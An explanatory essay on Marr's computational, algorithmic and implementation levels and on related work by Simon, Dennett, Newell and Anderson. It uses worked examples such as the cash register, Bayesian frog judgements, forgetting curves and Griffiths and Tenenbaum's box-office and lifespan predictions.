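# Marr's computational and algorithmic levels: explaining a system by the problem it solves

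## Marr's three levels of analysis

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways to describe any system that processes information, whether a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) worked them out in the 1970s, when he was studying vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and cognitive scientists still use them to say what kind of explanation a theory offers. With these levels, one can ask precisely whether the problem a system solves can explain what it does, even if its algorithm is unknown. This question arises for any system whose insides are hard to inspect.

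The three descriptions are:

- The computational level: what function the system computes, and why that function suits its task.
- The algorithmic level: the representations that the system uses, and the step-by-step procedure that turns input into output.
- The implementation level: how neurons, circuits or gears carry out the procedure physically.

The name "computational level" is a little misleading because it suggests the steps of a calculation, which this level leaves out. It describes a function in the mathematical sense, a mapping from each input to an output. Two people who reach the same answers by different methods have computed the same function using different algorithms.

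### The cash register

*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of Marr's book *Vision* (1982), explains the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register. The register adds. Addition maps the pair (3, 4) to 7, whatever notation the numbers are written in. Someone who knows the prices and knows that the register adds can predict the total on every receipt without opening the case.

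The register must also hold the numbers in some form. Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each representation makes some tasks easy and others hard. Multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals, for example. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true of binary.

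The algorithm depends on the representation. A cash register that uses Arabic numerals can add the way people learn in school, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying when a column exceeds 9. A binary machine carries when a column exceeds 1. The two machines follow different steps but reach the same total.

The level below the algorithm is the hardware that carries it out, such as toothed wheels in an old cash register or transistors in a new one. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left, carrying digits, may be following the same algorithm as the register, although the child and the machine have almost nothing physical in common.

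### What the system computes, and why

Marr put two things into the computational level. The "what" is addition. The "why" is the reason that addition, and not multiplication, is the right way to combine prices, and one finds that reason in the practice of shopping. People expect four things of a bill:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
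2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

These are the mathematician's rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr said it was a theorem that they define addition.

Strictly, the four rules do not determine addition. They are the axioms of a commutative group, and many other operations satisfy them. Adding hours on a clock face does, although eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. So does a cash register that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. It would charge about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item together, and all four rules would hold as long as it combined the piles by the same method. If the customer adds the two payments in the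 ordinary way, the third rule does exclude this register, but then the argument has assumed addition in order to derive it. For prices in whole pence, the rules do determine addition if we also expect n articles at a penny each to cost n pence. A threepenny article and a fourpenny article must then cost the same as seven penny articles, which is sevenpence.

The slip does little harm to Marr's larger point, but it shows that any claim that a task dictates one particular function needs proof. That proof may depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down because it seemed obvious.

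Why a brain computes a particular function depends on the physical world. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, give an example from the control of eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals that code the eye's velocity and sends out signals that code its position. To do this, it integrates velocity over time, in the sense of calculus. Integration is the right function because the distance between two successive positions of a real eye is the integral of its velocity. A network that computed something else, such as the factors of a number, would send the eye to the wrong place. The circuit suits its task because the mathematical relation between its input and output matches the relation between the eye's velocity and its change in position.

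As the same two philosophers complain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, readers of Marr have often dropped this second half and kept only the specification of the function. How much either half explains is still in dispute. The two philosophers also think that Marr made the second half look too easy. Everyone knows what a shop needs from a cash register, but researchers usually have to find out by observation and experiment what an animal's surroundings demand of a particular circuit, and they often revise their view of the task while studying the mechanism.

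### One function, many mechanisms

Different procedures can compute the same function, and different machines can run the same procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. An example from Marr's earlier work is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, noted that a digital computer can obtain it with the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm that needs quick memory, adders and multipliers, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates can obtain it optically and in parallel. The mathematical theory of the transform is the same for both. An example at the implementation level is a machine that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which ran the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

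Multiple realizability means that different machinery can compute the same function. A researcher who starts from the problem can therefore give an account of the function that stays correct whatever the machinery turns out to be, but cannot infer the machinery from that account. For example, knowing that a system adds is not enough to infer that it uses Arabic numerals.

Marr called the levels loosely coupled rather than wholly independent, and one of his examples was wiring. A conventional computer has roughly as many connections as gates, whereas a brain has something like ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires can grow individually and in three dimensions. Parallel algorithms therefore suit a brain better than a conventional chip.

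Marr's own research on stereo vision shows how separate the computational and algorithmic levels can be. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain recovers depth by matching marks in one image to marks in the other. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio derived two constraints on the matching. Each mark gets at most one match, since a physical mark can be in only one place at a time, and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere, since matter holds together. They published one algorithm using these constraints in 1976 and another in 1979. Psychophysical experiments, which measure what people perceive under controlled conditions, persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and uses roughly the second. They kept the same computational theory throughout, and it could be correct even though they had been wrong about the algorithm.

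### What Marr was reacting to

In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists made a series of exciting discoveries by recording from single nerve cells. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire vigorously when a small dark disc moves about in front of the eye. An intact frog turns towards the same disc and snaps at it, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". By 1972, Barlow claimed that describing what single cells do and how they influence one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

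Marr had shared the excitement. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, which proposed that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He came to find the theory disappointing even if it was true, because it did not help anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. It implied that the arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not explain why or what to store there. He felt the same about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but would not explain how a brain could build it or what it is for. Marr compared a scientist who hopes to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines a bird's feathers to find out how it flies. One has to understand aerodynamics before the shape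 of the feathers makes sense.

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) distinguished four levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms, the particular mechanisms that implement them, and the hardware. *Vision* (1982), published after Marr's death, combines the last two. In the conversation that closes the book, Marr agrees with Barlow that nothing else in the head is looking at what the cells do, but objects that Barlow's claim leaves out the theory of the task.

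Marr went further and held that the top level matters most, since one will usually understand an algorithm more readily from the problem than from the hardware. This advice has a mixed record. Pillow (2024), in *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, allows that it worked for simple problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress reasoned out how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of such a circuit. For recognising objects, Pillow argues, it is difficult even to state the problem in a useful form, and programs that learn from large collections of data have overtaken the designs that Marr and others derived from theory. He also doubts that the levels come apart in brains as they do in digital computers, given that in a brain the pattern of connections may simply be the computation. (Máté Lengyel took the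 other side of the debate, in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*.)

Much of Pillow's case is about where research should begin, and one can accept it and still think that a computational description, once found, explains a good deal. The point about object recognition is a more serious objection, because if nobody can say what the function is, beyond "whatever people do when they recognise things", then nobody can explain the system by the problem it solves.

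### Bayes' rule as a computational-level description

Many of the tasks that psychologists study require a judgement from incomplete evidence, and the function they most often propose for such tasks is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that a hypothesis H is true once one has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose a small dark speck moves past a frog, and 20% of such specks are insects while the rest are drifting debris. The 20% is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The speck moves in jerks, which insects do 90% of the time and debris 30% of the time. These figures are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the insect and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the debris, and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) is about 0.43. This is the posterior, the probability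 of an insect after the evidence. The jerky movement has more than doubled that probability, but debris is still more likely because it was much more common to begin with.

Counting cases gives the same number without multiplying probabilities. Of 100 specks, 20 are insects, of which 18 jerk, and 80 are debris, of which 24 jerk. So 18 of the 42 jerky specks, or about 43%, are insects. Counting remembered cases and multiplying probabilities are different algorithms for the same function. A frog whose behaviour fits the 43% might be using either one or, more likely, neither.

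Psychologists who build Bayesian models often cite Marr because their models describe what a good reasoner would conclude without specifying the steps. Rational analysis, John Anderson's method of predicting behaviour from the best solution to a task, takes the same approach. Bechtel and Shagrir point out a difference, however. Marr wanted to identify the function that the visual system actually computes, if in idealised form, whereas Bayesian modellers describe the function that a mind should compute and then assume that the mind comes close. Evidence that people fall short of the ideal therefore counts against that further assumption, which is not part of Marr's definition of the computational level.

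### Neural networks and their training

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed formula to the sum. The weights usually start at random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves the outputs by scoring them with a measure called the training objective. For a language model, this is typically how much probability the model gave to the actual next word. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score.

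Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. In their account, the computational level is the system's goal, which is to choose actions that maximise reward. The algorithmic level is Q-learning, a procedure that keeps revising its estimates of the future reward each move will bring, and the implementation level is the network itself. Engineers chose all three. But Q-learning is the algorithm by which the system learns, and the trained weights carry out another procedure that nobody wrote, which turns a screen image into a score for each possible move. In networks with billions of weights, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is hard to work out even what a single weight is for. Engineers can state the training objective in a line or two and still not know what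 algorithm the training has produced.

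## Why behaviour can follow from the problem alone

Economists often predict how a company will respond to a new tax without asking who runs it. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) sought to explain why such predictions can succeed by distinguishing two environments of any system that has a purpose. The outer environment is the system's surroundings. The inner environment is its own substance and organisation, such as a clock's gears or a company's managers and their habits. The system achieves its purpose if the two suit each other. A sundial is a good clock in Phoenix, a worse one in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter, although its inner environment is the same in all three places.

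One can set out Simon's argument in four steps:

1. The system has a goal.
2. Given that goal, the outer environment determines which behaviour would achieve it.
3. Some process has fitted the inner environment to the outer one, so that the system produces this behaviour.
4. The behaviour therefore "takes on the shape of the task environment", meaning the surroundings and the demands they make. Anyone who knows the goal and the task environment can predict it with few assumptions about the inside.

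From steps 1 and 2 we learn only what the system would have to do to succeed. The prediction that it will actually do so depends on step 3. (Anderson's rational analysis is a six-step method for making predictions of this kind.)

### Fur, motors, taxes and an ant

Many Arctic animals have white fur. Someone who had never examined one could predict this from the snow, because white animals are harder to see there. Simon pointed out that this person would also have to know that the animals are often hostile to one another, that they use their eyes to guide what they do, and that some process adapts them. He added that "white is the best colour for the Arctic" does not explain the fur unless we add natural selection or something that does the same job.

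In Simon's next example, an engineer did the fitting. A patent from 1919 describes a controller for the motor of a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. At the end of each stroke, one of two lugs on the bed pushes a lever, which turns the controller's shaft and reverses the motor. If we know how fast the bed moves, we can predict when the motor will reverse by measuring the distance between the lugs, without opening the controller. The patent hardly mentions particular parts. It claims "reversing means" and "field-weakening means", which many arrangements of switches could provide. The motor's construction affects the timing only if the work requires quicker reversals than the motor can make.

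Invented numbers can illustrate Simon's example of a firm facing a sales tax. Suppose a firm makes umbrellas for £2 each and sells 10 − p thousand of them a month at a price of p pounds. Its monthly profit in thousands of pounds is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest when p is 6. The government then puts a tax of £2 on each umbrella. Profit becomes (p − 4)(10 − p), which is highest when p is 7. A firm that maximises profit will therefore raise its price by £1 and absorb the other £1 of the tax. This prediction follows from the firm's goal, its costs and its customers' demand, whether the managers used calculus or adjusted the price until profit stopped rising.

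But they may have done neither. In 1939 the economists Hall and Hitch claimed that firms often just add a fixed mark-up to their costs, as Simon recounts in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. An umbrella firm that always adds £4 would have charged £6 before the tax, just as a profit-maximiser would. After the tax it charges £8 and earns £8,000 a month instead of the possible £9,000. The prediction fails because the firm's rule suited the old conditions and nothing has yet adapted it to the new ones.

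The last example is an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is full of bends and hard to describe geometrically, but Simon attributed this complexity to the beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with each pebble or ridge when it gets there. A robot of the same size with similar senses might leave much the same track if it were programmed to climb steep slopes at an angle and go round whatever it could not climb. Simon offered his explanation of the ant's path as a hypothesis to test. He then extended it to human thought, proposing that people are also quite simple and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour reflects their surroundings.

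Unlike the other examples, the ant's path is not the ideal solution. Simon noted that an ant is easy to trap in a long detour because it cannot see far ahead. A gull walking to the same spot would probably take a straighter line. To predict the ant's path, we need to know both the beach and the ant's rules for dealing with obstacles, and those rules are a rough description at the algorithmic level. The example supports Simon's claim that simple machinery can produce complicated behaviour, but it does not show that we can leave the machinery out.

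The extension to people has a further difficulty, because Simon counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Everything people have learned, including their methods for solving problems, then counts as part of the environment, so what is left inside is bound to look simpler.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

Behaviour is substantively rational, in Simon's terms, if it suits the goal within the limits that the conditions impose. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon illustrates substantive rationality with the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and a suitable number of calories. Given the prices and contents of the foods, the problem has only one solution, and all we need to know about the eater is the goal. Choosing that diet by luck would be substantively rational but not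 procedurally rational.

A puzzle from Simon's book shows how the two ideas differ in what they can explain. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Anyone who works this out can predict what a successful solver will write down.

The problem determines the answer, but we need a theory of the procedure to predict the order of the solver's steps and the time they take. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining nine digits to the remaining nine letters. At one a minute, a person working forty hours a week would need almost three years to test them all. With pencil and paper, a sensible method takes about ten minutes, because a little reasoning eliminates most of the possibilities. D + D is 10, so T must be 0. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9, and since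 T is 0, E must be 9.

Simon thought classical economists had managed without psychology because they were interested only in substantive rationality. If a firm seeks the maximum profit and always finds it, no discovery about human thinking could change the calculation. Leaving out psychology is harmless for a textbook firm that already knows its costs and demand, but real managers have to guess how much they could sell at each price, invent products, and plan for rivals who are also planning for them.

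For some problems, nobody can find the best solution even with complete information. A chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules, but neither people nor computers can generally calculate the best move. Simon reported that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the game before moving, and that they stop when they find a move that is good enough, which he called satisficing. If the best solution is so hard to find, we should ask what could have made anyone's behaviour match it.

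### What does the fitting

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe six processes that can fit behaviour to an environment. Thinking, learning and development operate within one lifetime, while genetic evolution, cultural evolution and market selection operate on populations. Each works only under certain conditions.

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants survive and reproduce better than others. Suppose 20% of the hares in a snowy country are white and the rest are brown, and 90% of the white hares and 30% of the brown ones survive each winter. Of every 100 hares, 18 white and 24 brown ones are left after the first winter, so 43% of the survivors are white. If both colours breed true and equally fast, the ratio of white to brown triples every winter, and after three winters 87% of the hares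 are white.

The arithmetic for the first winter is the same as for the frog and the jerky speck. Bhui and colleagues explain that one can read a model of selection as Bayes' rule, with each variant's initial share as its prior and its fitness as the likelihood.

The example also shows how the process fails. If no hare is white to begin with, there are no white hares to survive and breed, so the population stays brown however much snow there is. If the young do not inherit their parents' colour, the survivors' advantage is lost with each new generation. If the snow melts for good, the hares stay white for a while on brown ground, and a prediction of their colour based on the present landscape will be wrong.

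Even when all three conditions hold, selection may stop short of the best solution. Simon compared selection to a walker in California who only ever goes uphill. The walker may end up on Nob Hill, in San Francisco, and never reach Mount Whitney, the highest point in the state, because the route there goes down first. To predict where the walker will stop, we need to know the starting point as well as the landscape. Simon concluded that we cannot understand an evolving system with many such hills unless we know something of its history. This seriously qualifies his own argument, because a system's history is not part of its goal or present environment.

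Learning depends on feedback. Bhui and colleagues call an environment "kind" if the feedback is complete, unbiased, unambiguous and timely, and "wicked" if it is incomplete, delayed or misleading. For example, a diner who falls ill after a first meal at an excellent restaurant may never go back. The diner will then keep the false belief that the food is bad, because only another meal could correct it. There is some evidence that good feedback brings people closer to the ideal. In experiments on judgement, people generally make fewer errors when they can practise and see the results than when they read a description of the problem and answer once.

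People do not always find the best strategy, though. In an experiment that Simon described, people see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are one kind and 30% another, and they earn a reward for predicting the next symbol correctly. They could be right 70% of the time by always naming the more common symbol, but almost nobody does this, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. Instead, people look for a pattern and name each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

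Learners also need assumptions, since the same observations are compatible with many rules. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science prove that no algorithm is best in every environment. Bhui and colleagues infer that any assumption a learner relies on will be misleading in some environment. Suitable assumptions may come from evolution or from earlier learning. Learning can therefore fit behaviour to an environment only if the learner is already suited, at least roughly, to environments of that kind.

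Economists have used market selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. They argue that even if managers don't calculate anything, firms that happen to behave as if they were maximising profit will survive and the rest will go bankrupt. Simon objected that competition only weeds out firms that do worse than their present rivals, so an industry can settle on an arrangement far worse than the best one. Similarly, a country may keep an old system of measures that nobody would choose afresh, because the benefits of going metric never seem to justify the cost.

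Competition can also spread errors. In one game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If all the players are rational and know that the others are too, they all name 0. In experiments they name much higher numbers. A clever player who expects this should also name a higher number, and so follows the others' mistake instead of correcting it. Bhui and colleagues see the same thing in financial bubbles, where a trader who knows that a share is overpriced may still buy it in the hope of selling before the price falls. The opposite happens when people gain by doing what others are not doing. If too many firms are entering a small market, sensible firms stay out, and the number that enter ends up close to what the theory of rational players predicts.

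Sometimes the predicted behaviour appears even though nothing has adapted the individuals to their task. For example, shoppers with £12 each might buy a random number of melons, from none to as many as they can afford. At £1 a melon they buy six on average, and at £2 they buy three. Demand falls when the price rises, as it would if the shoppers weighed costs and benefits, but here the only cause is that their money runs out sooner.

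Simon cites experiments with computer traders whose only rule is never to sell below a certain price or never to buy above one. Markets of these traders approach the balance of supply and demand almost as quickly as markets of rational traders. So even if analysing the problem correctly predicts how a system behaves, that doesn't prove that anyone in the system has solved the problem.

The remaining processes can also fail when circumstances change. According to Bhui and colleagues, children who grow up in hostile surroundings remain unusually alert to threats long after moving to another household. Customs that suited one place may do harm when people migrate to another. Thinking can respond to new circumstances within seconds, but only if the thinker's beliefs are roughly true. A thinker must also decide how long to think, and that decision takes thought too. Some fixed habit has to end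 this regress, and a slower process such as evolution may have supplied it.

Any of these processes may also fit behaviour to a stand-in for the goal. The brain's reward signals usually lead an animal towards things that help it survive, but an addictive drug can trigger them without any such benefit. Predictions that assume the animal's goal is survival will then be wrong. Knowing about the reward signals would improve them, but nobody could infer those signals from the goal and the environment alone.

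### Predicting by assuming rationality

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Allen Newell, who worked with Simon for decades, also proposed to predict behaviour by assuming that a system does the sensible thing. In both theories, the prediction depends on what the system knows about its surroundings and not just on the surroundings, which matters when the system has false information.

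In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but both methods are hopeless in practice for a good chess program. It is easier to assume that the computer will make the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information it has (the intentional stance). Dennett claims only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires makes prediction possible, not that it really has them. He adds that we may switch between stances as we please.

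The intentional stance works when we have reason to think that a system's design is nearly optimal, so it too depends on some process that fits the system to its problem. Dennett's example is a planet of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection has shaped them, we can find out what endangers them and what sustains them, and predict that they will mostly avoid the dangers and seek what they need.

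Dennett acknowledges that the method is limited in practice because the player may not be good enough at chess to find the machine's best move. A beginner can safely predict that a strong program will win without knowing what it will play next. Dennett also observes that when a prediction fails, we usually suppose that the system lacked some information before we question its rationality. That is often a reasonable guess, but it makes the assumption of rationality hard to refute.

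In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) described computer systems at a level above their programs. At this level, an agent consists of a body that can act, goals and knowledge, and its behaviour follows one law, which Newell called the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. For example, if a woman knows where a restaurant is and has promised to meet a friend there, the friend does not need to know how her memory stores the address to expect her to arrive.

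Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. Newell thought the knowledge level exists in the same sense as a computer's circuits and programs, though he considered it only an approximation that might miss much of a system's behaviour.

The principle of rationality also leaves many choices open. It does not cover an agent whose goals conflict, or one who cannot tell whether an action will succeed. Newell considered extra rules for these cases, such as preferring an action that serves two goals over an action that serves one, but concluded that no set of rules would determine what an agent does in every situation. If two roads lead to the restaurant and the woman also wants to save effort, she will take the shorter one. If the roads are equally long, her friend can predict that she will arrive but not which road she will take.

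## Deriving behaviour from a goal and an environment

Newell's principle of rationality predicts that the woman will come to the restaurant, but not how long she will take to recall its name on the way. That prediction requires numbers, and John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, devised rational analysis to supply them. Anderson explained in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment, not from assumptions about how the mind is built. According to *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999), one of his motives was that psychologists could usually think of many algorithms that fitted the same data.

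### The six steps

Anderson and Robert Milson's 1989 paper on memory was the first to use the method. The six steps are easiest to follow with that example.

1. Goal. The researcher starts with a rough idea of what the system is for and turns it into a precise statement of what counts as success. A good memory makes the items that its owner needs now easy to reach, without wasting effort on the rest.
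2. Environment. From records of the system's surroundings, or from assumptions about them, the researcher builds a mathematical model. For memory, the model gives the probability that a person will need a particular item now, given how often and how recently the person has used it. Anderson called this the need probability.
3. Computational limits. The researcher adds as few assumptions as possible about what the system cannot do. Anderson assumed only that people consider memories one after another and that considering each one has a fixed cost.
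4. Optimal behaviour. The researcher derives the ideal solution from the first three steps. The result is a function that gives the best behaviour in each situation.
5. Data. The researcher compares this function with what people do in experiments.
6. Revision. If the two disagree, the researcher changes the goal, the environment or the limits and derives the ideal solution again.

The ideal solution for memory is to consider items in order of need probability and stop when p × G is less than C, where p is the next item's need probability, G is the gain from finding the right item and C is the effort of considering one. If finding the right name is worth 50 units of effort and considering each name takes one unit, the search should stop when the need probability falls below 1 in 50. A colleague's name with a need probability of 1 in 10 is therefore worth considering, but the name of a hotel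 from ten years ago, at 1 in 1,000, is not. Failing to recall the hotel's name is efficient by this standard.

Step 4 is a matter of mathematics, although the mathematics may be too hard for anyone to do. The first three steps require judgement, and some critics complain that researchers choose goals and priors to fit behaviour that they already know about. Step 3 is the only one that refers to the inside of the system, and Anderson kept it deliberately thin. (Resource-rational analysis, a later extension, takes the costs of computation much more seriously.)

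Chater and Oaksford add a warning about step 4. A mind that does nearly as well as possible need not behave much like the ideal, although researchers usually assume it will. Suppose a driver must deliver parcels to every village round a lake. The clockwise route is 30 miles and the anticlockwise route, because of a one-way street, is 31. A driver who goes anticlockwise does almost as well as possible, yet visits the villages in the opposite order to the ideal driver.

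### Forgetting what is unlikely to come up again

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of his own forgetting. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited for between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then measured how much effort his earlier learning saved him when he learned the lists again. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fitted his results with a power function, in which the delay is raised to a fixed power:

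savings (%) = 47.56 × (delay in hours)^(−0.126)

The formula gives savings of about 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Each time the delay doubles, whether from one hour to two or from one week to two, the savings shrink by about 8% of their current value. Many psychologists had expected an exponential function, in which memory loses the same fraction every hour. If Ebbinghaus had kept forgetting at the average rate of the first day, he would have retained almost nothing after a month.

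Rational analysis can explain this shape if people's need for a piece of information declines in the same way. Anderson and Milson had assumed that it does, using statistical models of library loans and computer files. But it was not clear that the demands on a person's memory resemble the demands on a library. Anderson and Schooler therefore replaced the borrowed model with counts from three records of everyday life:

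- Words in *New York Times* headlines. To decide whether to read an article, a reader has to recall what the words in the headline refer to.
- Words that other people said to young children, who had to recall what each word meant.
- The senders of the electronic mail that Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. Each message required him to recall something about the sender.

In all three records, how often and how recently an item had appeared predicted whether it would appear next, and the relationships had the same form as those in memory experiments.

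Schooler and Anderson (1991), in *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?*, did this for the children's records, which contained more than 18,500 utterances averaging about eight words each. Their program took the first 100 utterances and recorded how often each word had occurred and how long ago it had last occurred. It then checked which of those words occurred in utterance 101. Next it took utterances 2 to 101 and checked utterance 102, and so on to the end.

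The longer ago a word had last occurred, the less likely it was to occur in the next utterance. A power function accounted for 98% of the variation in this probability, an exponential function for 88% and a straight line for 55%. The probability also rose with the number of earlier mentions, in almost a straight line. A straight line, which is a power function with an exponent of 1, accounted for 98% of the variation in this case.

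The spacing of past uses also affects memory. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Glenberg, people studied items twice and took a test later. They remembered more from closely spaced study sessions if the test came soon, and more from widely spaced sessions if it came late. Anderson and Schooler thought that no existing theory of the mechanism explained this result together with the power functions for forgetting and practice. The structure of the environment may explain it. If a family says "candles" several times in one afternoon and then not for weeks, the birthday is probably over and the word is unlikely to come up again soon. A word like "dentist" that has come up at long intervals may well do so again after another long interval.

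The records of speech and news support a prediction about the shape of the forgetting curve, but not about its steepness. To predict recall time from the need for a memory, Anderson and Schooler had to assume that people examine memories in order of need, so that recall time depends on how many others come first. They also had to assume that a few memories have high odds of being useful and most have odds near zero, in a distribution that follows a power function. Under these assumptions, if need declines as a power function of delay, recall time grows as a power function of delay, but the two exponents may differ.

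Some researchers even doubt that the curve is a power function. Chater and Oaksford report that averaging many people's results can produce a power function that fits none of them individually. Others have found power functions in individuals too, and Ebbinghaus tested only himself, so his results were not averaged across people.

Memory may also shape the environment. The people who wrote the headlines and spoke to the children may have mentioned recent things partly because those came to mind easily. An experiment by R. B. Anderson and colleagues, which Chater and Oaksford describe, avoids this problem because the experimenters controlled how likely a memory was to be needed. Participants memorised strings of digits and kept them in mind for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. Only some trials ended in a test, and the experimenters varied how likely a test was after each delay. The forgetting curves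 changed to reflect these probabilities, though not exactly.

This work used no facts about how the brain stores a memory or why the memory becomes harder to reach. The stored trace might fade, newer memories might interfere with it, or the person might no longer come across the cues that used to bring it back. The analysis does not even require a search through memories one at a time. Anderson and Schooler preferred a process that works on many memories at once and gives more resources to those with higher need probabilities, but they pointed out that their analysis did not commit them to any mechanism.

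### Predicting a total from an amount seen so far

For some tasks, rational analysis yields the specific number a person should give. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked students to predict, for example, how much a film would take in total at the box office if it had taken $40 million so far.

Let t be the amount a film has made so far and T its eventual total. The prior describes how common different totals are. Most films make modest sums and a few make enormous ones, and the distribution is roughly a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−g). A larger g makes big successes rarer. If g is 1, a total of $200 million is half as probable as one of $100 million, and if g is 2, it is a quarter as probable.

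The likelihood is the probability that we would hear about the film at this point. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that the moment is random, so t is equally likely to be any amount between zero and T. The probability of any particular t is then proportional to 1/T. For example, a film that eventually makes $50 million earns one-fiftieth of its total while going from $40 million to $41 million, and a film that makes $100 million earns one-hundredth. If both totals were equally common, a film that we hear about at that point would be twice as likely to have the smaller total.

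Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the prior by the likelihood:

P(T | t) ∝ T^(−g) × 1/T = T^(−(g+1)), for every T of at least t

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the probability that the total exceeds some amount x, we integrate this expression from x upwards and divide by its integral from t upwards. The result is simple:

P(T > x | t) = (t / x)^g

A reasonable guess is the median, the amount that the total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Setting the probability to one-half and solving for x gives:

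x = 2^(1/g) × t

The best prediction is therefore a fixed multiple of the amount so far. The multiple is 2 if g is 1, and about 1.33 if g is 2.43. For the real distribution of film takings it is about 1.5, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7. A film that has taken $40 million should therefore make about $60 million in total, and one that has taken $6 million about $9 million.

The median is the best guess if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the mean, which is g/(g − 1) times the amount so far. For the $40 million film that is about $96 million, because a few blockbusters raise the mean. If only a nearly exact guess earns a reward, the best guess is barely above $40 million, where the probability is highest. The students were told nothing about penalties, so the environment alone did not determine which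 guess was ideal.

The prediction depends just as much on the assumption about the random moment. Suppose we instead followed every film until it reached $40 million and predicted its total then. A film heading for $100 million would be as sure to reach that point as one heading for $50 million, so having reached it would be no reason to favour the smaller total. The factor of 1/T disappears, the multiple becomes 2^(1/(g−1)), and the prediction for the same film rises from $60 million to about $106 million.

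### Lifespans and pharaohs

The multiplying rule would be absurd for human lives. As Griffiths and Tenenbaum remark, nobody who met a girl of 10 and her grandfather of 75 would multiply both ages by 1.5 and predict that she will die at 15 and he at 112. Lifespans follow a bell-shaped curve, with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. (The standard deviation measures the spread. About two-thirds of the cases in a bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean.)

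With this prior, the best prediction for a young man is close to the average lifespan, whether he is 18 or 39, because his age rules out few of the common lifespans. The prediction begins to rise as his age approaches the average, and is about 85 for a man of 75 and about 101 for a man of 96. These predictions have no simple formula, but a computer can find them with the same steps as before.

Other totals, such as the reigns of the pharaohs, follow an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then tails off exponentially. The probability of a total T is proportional to T × e^(−T/β), where β sets the typical length. When we multiply by 1/T, the T in front cancels and leaves a plain exponential, for which the expected time remaining is the same however much time has passed. The best prediction is therefore the time so far plus a constant, β × ln 2. For the real pharaohs β is about 9.3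 years, so the best prediction is about six and a half years more than a pharaoh has already reigned.

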